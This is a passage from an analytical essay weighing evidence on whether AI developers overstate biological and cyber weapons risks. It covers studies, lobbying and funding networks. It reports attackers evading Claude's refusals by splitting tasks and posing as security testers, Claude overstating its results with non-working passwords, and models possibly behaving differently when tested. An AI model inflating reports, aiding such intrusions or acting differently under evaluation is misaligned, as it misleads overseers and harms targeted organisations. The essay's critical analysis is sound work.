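Premise 3 is largely false for OpenAI on these bills. The company tried to narrow the EU's draft, opposed SB 1047 after it was amended, sought to displace state laws, and chose the weaker Massachusetts bill. It preferred light rules that were the same everywhere. That preference fits poorly with Altman's warnings, and it may be worse for the public than trying to shut out competitors if the weapons risk is serious. But critics who make this complaint are accusing OpenAI of wanting too little regulation.

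Premise 3 is harder to judge for Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson said in September 2026 that the company had been calling for regulation for several years (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). That is true, but the kind of regulation it called for changed. In 2024 Anthropic asked California not to prescribe what safety plans contained. By 2026 it wanted outsiders to test its models every six months. It had also become a much larger company, so a fixed cost that would have been a nuisance in 2024 was trivial by 2026. A sceptic can reasonably suspect that Anthropic supported stricter rules once it could easily afford them.

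WIRED also noted that Anthropic had put much less political effort into state laws on job losses, data centres and the effects of chatbots on children, issues that worry voters more than catastrophic risk does. Fernandez replied that the company was already discussing other issues with legislators. A sceptic could take the narrow focus as a sign that Anthropic prefers laws it can easily obey. But people who think catastrophic misuse is the most serious danger, as Amodei ranked it in his letter to Newsom, would also be expected to focus on it.

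That letter contains the best evidence against the sceptic's reading of the change. Amodei wrote in August 2024 that AI might enable serious misuse within one to three years, and that prescriptive rules could make more sense in perhaps two or three years, once developers had established best practices. Anthropic began asking for outside audits and tests about two years later. It had announced the shift and the reason for it in advance, when it was still small enough for such rules to be a real burden.

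## What tests show about AI and weapons

Premise 4 of the accusation is that developers overstate the risk of weapons misuse. To test it, researchers need to know how much a model adds to what an attacker could already get from a search engine. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this the marginal risk. Most of its 25 authors were academics or worked for non-profits, though a few worked for companies that benefit from open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

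Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating how much open models increase the danger of misuse. An analyst specifies the attacker and the method, works out how great the danger would be without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model increases the danger, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of the studies incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be sound, but cannot show by itself that open models increase the danger.

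The right comparison depends on the question. Researchers should compare a model with the internet to find out whether it is dangerous at all. If the question is whether a developer should publish the weights, researchers should compare the open version with a closed one, whose safeguards may also fail. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not make such comparisons systematically.

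### The first biology studies

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on open models and biological weapons. The researchers, most of whom worked at MIT or the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, recruited 17 people, from complete beginners to biology graduate students, to pose as bioterrorists and ask Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to it. Participants questioned both the original model, which nearly always refused, and a version that other developers had retrained to answer everything. The retraining had cost about $200, compared with about $5 million to train the original.

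No participant collected all the information needed within one to three hours, though one came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models in future would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however good the safeguards. The experiment supports the claim about safeguards, since cheap retraining removed Llama 2's. It does not show how much the model helped, because nobody attempted the task with only a search engine.

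The anonymous blogger 1a3orn made that objection in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), after checking the biological citations in a policy paper on open models. 1a3orn proposed two requirements. The model must provide information that people cannot easily find elsewhere, and lacking that information must be a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If the main obstacle is equipment or laboratory skill, a better-informed attacker still can't make the weapon. 1a3orn thought none of the cited work gave good evidence on these points, and complained that the foundation Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of the weak papers.

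In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee agreed that none of the papers showed existing models increasing the risk, but added that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to share. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking laws based on secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning. Anthropic was in that position in 2023. 1a3orn considered its statements the best evidence in the policy paper, but outsiders could not see the data behind them, and Anthropic declined to tell Semafor more about its findings for the article *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

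The first public study with a proper comparison group came from RAND, a non-profit research institute. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had 15 teams of researchers plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, and the rest also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9. Plans made with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, but Mouton and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. They also found that the chatbots' worrying answers mostly repeated what was already online.

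A difference is not statistically significant if chance alone could fairly easily have produced one as large, but a real difference may still exist. Suppose a chatbot doubles a novice's chance of success, from 10% to 20%. In a trial with 50 people in each group, the typical result would be 5 successes against 10, which is not significant by the usual tests. RAND's study was much smaller, with only four teams in the comparison group, so one unusually good team could hide a real effect. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot, and that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful.

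RAND was less cautious when it publicised the result. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The study had fifteen teams, too few to establish that.

OpenAI ran a larger trial, published in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Each participant answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically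 significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. Unlike the students, the experts with access to GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse requests, so the trial does not show whether experts generally benefit more.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, though it is hard to say which result would have served it better. A frightening finding might have helped it argue for licensing, while a reassuring one would help it sell GPT-4. It reported "at most a mild uplift", which is about what the data support.

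Later that year, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review co-written by Sara Hooker of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, concluded that the available studies were often speculative and did not point to an immediate risk. These results count against the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already dangerous, but Anthropic had not made that claim. In a blog post that 1a3orn quotes, the company judged that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone, that this effect was "likely small today", and that it might become serious within two to three years. The early trials agree that the effect was small at the time, but they could not test whether it would become serious later.

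### What models know about virology

In April 2025 Jasper Götting of SecureBio and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and respondents must pick every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. Experts scored 21.1% on the questions that need no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which an AI developer used the test on its own model. The best model in Götting's study outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

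That result weakens Ng's claim that a chatbot's help is like telling an aspiring Olympian to find a good coach and train hard. A diagnosis of a particular failed experiment is much more specific, and is roughly what a senior colleague would provide. But the test measures what a model knows when an expert has written the question. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

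*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how beginners did on biology tasks with and without AI. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming skills, usually did one longer computer task each, with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The AI users could choose among several models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

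Across the tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also answered four of the sets of questions, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models often did better still on their own, which suggests that the novices made them less accurate. There were few participants, and they knew whether they had AI, but neither limitation easily explains an effect this large.

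Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the closed models they used, despite the safeguards. If novices can get past a closed model's refusals this easily, publishing the weights adds less danger than it would if the safeguards were effective, at least for users the developer does not catch. This supports the critics who defend open models, but not the claim that the information is useless.

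In 2025 RAND also published a much more alarming view than it had a year earlier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The two publications conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they concern different generations of models and rest on different evidence. Examples can show that a model gives correct guidance, but researchers have to watch people try to follow it to learn whether they can.

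### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on that point comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body set up by the leading AI developers), Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board and commented on the trial's design, but neither had authority over it.

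The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials and a harmless virus. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The developers' usual filters on dangerous topics were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain a poor result.

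Hong and colleagues decided in advance to count how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of those with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of those without it (6.6%), so AI made no visible difference by that measure. The study, partly funded by companies accused of exaggerating the danger, provides the strongest single result in favour of premise 4.

The trial is still not strong evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. Beforehand, the researchers had assumed that about 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. Based on the success rate they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from about 7% to about 12%.

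The partial results, however, were slightly better for the AI group. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance, to 2.62.

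A multiplier of 1.4 is far below the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues found with similar models on computer tasks. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast fits 1a3orn's second requirement. Knowing what to do was only part of the difficulty. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what to do with one's hands. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these mistakes.

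The researchers expected cell culture to be hard because biologists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. This is evidence against the view that the need for hands-on skill will keep beginners from making weapons. Patient beginners can sometimes do tasks that experts expect to be hard, with or without AI.

Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. But they could study outside the four-hour sessions and might have more training than an undergraduate. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and developers have since released several stronger generations.

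Earlier hands-on laboratory studies, including work by Anthropic and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, were rare and either very small (ten people or fewer) or short, according to Hong and colleagues. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review for governments that Bengio leads, for the point that little research has tested whether high scores carry over to the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and contributed to the company's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic also ran its trials itself, so they deserve less weight than the Active Site trial.

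*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently during tests could therefore look safer than it is.

Specialised AI tools, such as those biologists use to design proteins, are now a concern as well as chatbots. These tools normally take expertise to operate, but RAND has raised the possibility that an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, could run them for someone who lacks it. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects biologists to use agents this way within a few years. Most of the specialised tools are open source and have no safeguards, so restricting general-purpose models would leave part of the risk in place.

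These studies don't settle how much uplift is too much, and OpenAI and Hong and colleagues both noted that researchers have no agreed answer. If almost nobody tries to make such a weapon, multiplying a novice's chance of success by 1.4 adds very little to the expected number of attacks. But a successful attack could kill a great many people, so someone who thinks a few groups are trying might reasonably find even that increase unacceptable.

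### The espionage report of November 2025

Researchers have less need for harmless stand-ins when they test cyberattacks, because they can let a model attack a copy of real software. They can also study real incidents. The best known is the spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November 2025. LeCun dismissed the campaign as a "dubious" basis for regulation.

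By Anthropic's account, the hackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The hackers got around Claude's refusals by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. They mostly used ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

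Anthropic's report left out the usual technical traces, so nobody outside the company could check the 80% to 90% figure. Some security researchers also doubted that Claude could work so independently for attackers when it often frustrated their own efforts. But Anthropic admitted that Claude made things up and that most of the break-ins failed. This makes the account more believable, because a company inventing a frightening story would probably have left those details out.

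Even if every detail is accurate, the report does not measure how much risk Claude added. A state-sponsored group can already hire skilled hackers, so Claude may have saved it labour without giving it any new ability. Measuring the added risk would require knowing how many people the group would have needed without Claude, or how many fewer targets it could have attempted, which Anthropic could not know from its own records. The case is also little evidence against open models in particular, since the hackers used a closed one. Because Anthropic could monitor its users, it found the campaign and shut the accounts, though only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

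According to Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical in 2025, but its 2026 edition refers to real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by states. This shows that a large group of experts took such incidents seriously, but it does not independently confirm Anthropic's account if the experts were relying on that account.

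### Claude Mythos Preview

The evidence about Claude Mythos Preview is much better, because outsiders could test the model. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so they could repair their software first.

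Many people were sceptical. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one reaction that the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not try the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin replies to critics of his video about the model and puts the odds that people had overstated its abilities at 50/50.

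The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was among the first outsiders to test Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks that take many steps. However, Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems. The simulated networks had weaknesses for the model to find and lacked the staff who watch for intruders at a well-run company.

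In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed together. An attacker needs both the skill of finding a flaw in software and the skill of writing an exploit, a method of using the flaw to break in.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests on exploits into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Critics who had said the two models were equally good were relying on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

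The evidence on Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws was mixed. After its release, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use to the search for flaws, so a large search with older models might have found many of the same ones. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a widely used program already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

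Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that wide access to them would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, also found significant advances but noted that earlier models were already capable. So Anthropic's warning was largely justified about exploits, but outsiders could not confirm as big an advance in finding flaws. Premise 4 is mostly false for cyberattacks in 2026.

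A seven-month lead also means that other developers would reach the same level within about seven months if the trend continued. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a head start of only months, and restricting open models would do the same if those models keep following closely behind.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. They based this on three stated assumptions: defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and improvements in AI would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic's restricted release was an attempt to preserve the defenders' better access. The assumption about a stable balance looks much less safe than it did in 2024, but their judgement may well have been right when they made it.

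### The forecasts of 2023

In 2023, Anthropic expected models to become much more useful for biology within two to three years, and on written and computer-based tasks they did. The results from the Virology Capabilities Test and from Zhang and colleagues come from models released by mid-2025. The 2023 criticism that a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would find no longer holds, though it was true of many answers at the time.

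Amodei made a stronger forecast to the Senate, that models without safeguards might well supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon by some point between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At the start of that period, the Active Site trial found that models still made basic mistakes and did not help more novices finish the work. This counts against the early end of his forecast, but it isn't evidence about the models of mid-2026. He was also forecasting what models would be able to do, so the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong.

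Gopal and colleagues were right that users could cheaply remove the safeguards from a model with published weights. Their larger claim, that future open models would give people enough help to acquire a pandemic virus, has not been tested in the laboratory.

Ng's record is also mixed. He expected laboratory work to remain a serious obstacle, and for beginners in 2025 it was. He also expected AI to help defenders against cyberattacks more than it helped attackers. The surge of repairs in the spring of 2026 fits that prediction, but it happened while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from almost everyone else. It therefore does not show what happens once attackers have an equally good model.

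Independent forecasters overestimated both the success rate in the laboratory trial and the help from AI, so they did no better than the companies. Before the results were known, subject-matter experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. An honest person could therefore have expected more help from AI than the trial found, so even if the developers were too pessimistic, that is weaker evidence that they knew they were exaggerating.

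## Warnings from people without a commercial stake

The accusation ends by claiming that a commercial motive explains the weapons warnings better than the evidence does. Defenders of the companies reply that scientists with nothing to sell give the same warnings. That is partly true, but some of those scientists worry mainly about risks other than weapons, and many organisations that warn about AI have relied on one donor with close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

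### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, earned a lot from AI before he started warning about it. Google paid $44 million for a company he had started, and he worked at Google for ten years before retiring in 2023 to speak freely, according to Fortune (2024). He was also an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer far smaller than OpenAI. Costly rules would probably hurt Cohere more than its larger rivals, so his investment gives him a reason to play the danger down.

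Hinton's first warnings were vague about weapons. In May 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, he said it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing AI. In his Nobel banquet speech in December 2024, he warned of people using AI to create terrible new viruses, and in September 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that an ordinary person with AI's help would soon be able to build a bioweapon. By then Anthropic had been warning about biology for two years. Hinton is not a biologist, so his opinion carries much more weight on how fast models will improve than on whether a beginner could grow a virus.

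Yoshua Bengio raised misuse earlier. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told the Senate that recent progress had led him, Hinton and even LeCun to revise their estimates of when AI would match human abilities. In an essay based on that testimony, he listed misuse by bad actors among the possible catastrophes, alongside loss of control. Bengio is a university professor, but he has had financial interests. He co-founded Element AI, a start-up sold in 2020, and since June 2025 he has led LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Bengio can raise money more easily if donors think AI is dangerous, but he has no product that licensing would protect from competitors.

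Stuart Russell is a weaker witness on this subject. Red Sky Alliance's *AI to Create BioWeapons ?* describes all three witnesses at the July 2023 hearing as warning of harms such as terrorists making bioweapons. But in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) introduced his work as research on how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He has also campaigned for years against weapons that choose their own targets, but that campaign is about armies and has little to do with terrorists using chatbots. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start his research centre at Berkeley in 2016.

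In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig urged California to adopt SB 1047, which they called the bare minimum for effective regulation. OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic gave it only lukewarm support. The four were therefore asking for more than the companies wanted, although LeCun has said that scientists like Hinton and Bengio inadvertently help companies that want to shut out competitors.

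### Warnings from before 2023

OpenAI discussed chemical and biological weapons when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Amodei raised the subject in the Senate that July. Anyone who warned about this misuse of AI before then is unlikely to have got the idea from the companies' lobbying.

In March 2022 Fabio Urbina, who worked at a small drug-discovery firm, and three colleagues described an experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They took a program that normally avoids toxic molecules and set it to seek them out. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They had prepared the work for a conference held by the Swiss government's laboratory for protection against chemical weapons. The experiment showed that AI can help design toxic molecules, but they made none of them, so it did not test whether AI can help with production.

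Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, warned in November 2022 that thousands of people might soon be able to release new pandemics. He worried mainly about the spread of laboratory techniques and about scientists publishing lists of dangerous viruses. A US government commission had warned in 2021 that AI could help someone engineer a pathogen, but it is a poor example of an independent source because Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, chaired it and several members came from large technology companies.

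Companies therefore did not invent the idea that AI could help people make weapons. But none of these early warnings was about a chatbot coaching a beginner, which is the danger behind most of the proposed rules. Esvelt and colleagues addressed that danger in June 2023, reporting that within an hour, students without scientific training had got chatbots to suggest possible pandemic viruses and explain how to make them. The study had no comparison group using a search engine.

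Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who had worked on pandemics long before chatbots, argued in *Science* in August 2024 that governments should require safety tests for the most capable biological AI models. Governments had already raised the issue in November 2023, when 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed particular concern about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories included China, which had no reason to help American companies keep Chinese models off the market. But a diplomatic declaration is a compromise over wording, and the signatories did not each investigate the danger first.

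Specialists with no product to sell have also published reassuring findings. The US National Academies concluded in March 2025 that the biological AI tools available at the time could not design a new virus, although within six months researchers had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. In the summer of 2026 SecureBio, the non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, reviewed the risk from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, SecureBio rated the risk of catastrophe through known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and through new ones as low but very uncertain. SecureBio would be unlikely to publish such ratings if it wanted only to frighten people.

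### The extinction statement of May 2023

Supporters of regulation often cite a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, and so did Altman and Hassabis. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists four signatories from Anthropic's leadership: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah.

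The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war but does not claim that AI would cause either. It does not mention terrorists, licences, compulsory tests or open-weight models. The Center kept it short so that people who disagreed about the details could sign. Hinton's signature is good evidence that he took the risk of extinction seriously, but not that he agreed with Altman about licensing or with Amodei about biology.

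### Open Philanthropy and its ties to the companies

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped to create. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing regime, had one who had come directly from OpenAI.

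Open Philanthropy had also given $15.5 million to RAND that spring, $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) since 2019, and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety a few months before the extinction statement.

The foundation had close links to the developers. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) disclosed that the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. It also disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who was then an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to the foundation. The grant gave the foundation no shares, but Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic. By 2023 a senior Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had joined the trust that oversees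 Anthropic.

In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) described this as Silicon Valley covertly influencing the government from inside. "Covertly" is a bit strong, since Politico found some of the fellows' backgrounds on Horizon's own website. But a senator's visitors would not have known who was paying the adviser in the room. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

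Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. He said the officer on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his investment to charity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said it did not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said it valued ideological diversity. RAND and CSET said donors did not control their findings.

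Some of the critics' complaints conflict with one another. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would help bring in licensing, which would entrench the leading companies. She and others also feared that talk of distant catastrophe would distract Congress from bias, privacy and copyright, where new rules would constrain those companies. Only the first complaint fits the accusation that developers use weapons warnings to shut out competitors, because in the second the companies gain from having fewer rules.

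There is some evidence for that first complaint. In April 2023, a month before Altman's testimony, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document was not final. Yet two months later Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". If the network was working for Anthropic, it was promoting a policy that one of the company's founders rejected. Soon afterwards, however, Amodei asked the Senate for tests that came close to a licence.

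Senator Ted Cruz took up the subject in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a second Politico investigation, which found that RAND staff had written substantial drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Much of the letter is about censorship, and Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. But RAND's work on the order is an example of a grantee helping to write a rule.

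In January 2024, after receiving these grants, RAND published the trial that found no significant help from chatbots in planning a biological attack. That result would not have served a donor who wanted to frighten Congress about bioweapons.

### Why ten warnings can count for fewer than ten

Suppose an expert is twice as likely to warn about AI and bioweapons if the danger is real as if it isn't. One such warning doubles the odds that the danger is real. If ten experts each study separate evidence and all warn, the odds double ten times, increasing by a factor of about 1,000. But if all ten rely on the same experiment alone, their warnings together double the odds only once.

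Most cases fall in between. If the errors of *n* equally reliable estimates have a pairwise correlation of *r*, the average of those estimates is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten estimates are therefore as accurate as about 1.8 independent estimates if the correlation is 0.5, and about 5.3 if it is 0.1. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who warn about AI, but it is clearly not zero.

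Much of the evidence in biology comes from a small group of people. SecureBio staff worked on the Llama 2 experiment, the virology test and the trial of beginners doing computer tasks. If a newspaper quotes Esvelt, a developer publishes its model's virology score and an official cites both, the public hears three warnings that rely heavily on one organisation. Its work may be excellent, but repeating it doesn't make it more likely to be right.

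Shared funding can have a similar effect without changing anyone's mind. Imagine that 10 out of 100 biologists are worried about AI, and a foundation pays those ten to write about it full time. All ten are sincere, but the public hears far more from them than from the other 90. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. That is a good defence of the experts' honesty, but it also means that counting their warnings can give a misleading picture of how many experts are worried.

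Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave more than $580 million to build up research on catastrophic AI risks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The foundation has acknowledged that it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

Its financial ties to Anthropic may be growing. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He can no longer profit from it, but as long as the charity keeps the shares, its grant budget depends on Anthropic's success. Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at about $37.8 billion in March 2026, when Anthropic was worth far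 less than it is now. It also predicted that some of the money would reach groups that evaluate the company. METR, which tests AI models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from the developers' employees.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says the foundation does serve Anthropic's interests and won't fund her organisation for that reason. But Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which has criticised Amodei for asking for too little regulation.

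Hinton's warnings and the Swiss conference experiment depend on this money far less than SecureBio's or RAND's work does, so each adds more to the case. But the experiment was about chemical design, and Hinton has no special knowledge of biology. The best-informed warnings about beginners making biological weapons come mostly from people inside the network.

### Sceptics without a product

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that people will misuse AI but think restricting models is the wrong response. They argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective, because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so more people will be able to build one. They have also argued that safety isn't a property of a model, since the same answer can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. On this view, the best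 defences are often outside the model. Email providers can filter out phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also avoids leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. It works less well if a defence takes much longer to build than an attack, which is Amodei's main worry about biology. They can reply that this is a reason to start building defences now, because restricting models will only delay the problem.

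The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, distrusts the companies and their choice of dangers. In October 2024 its researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued that the focus on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had pushed aside discussion of how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and targeting. They wanted to keep commercial models out of such systems. That would severely restrict the leading developers, some of which sell to the military, so the institute is not arguing for the light regulation that Andreessen or Sacks would like.

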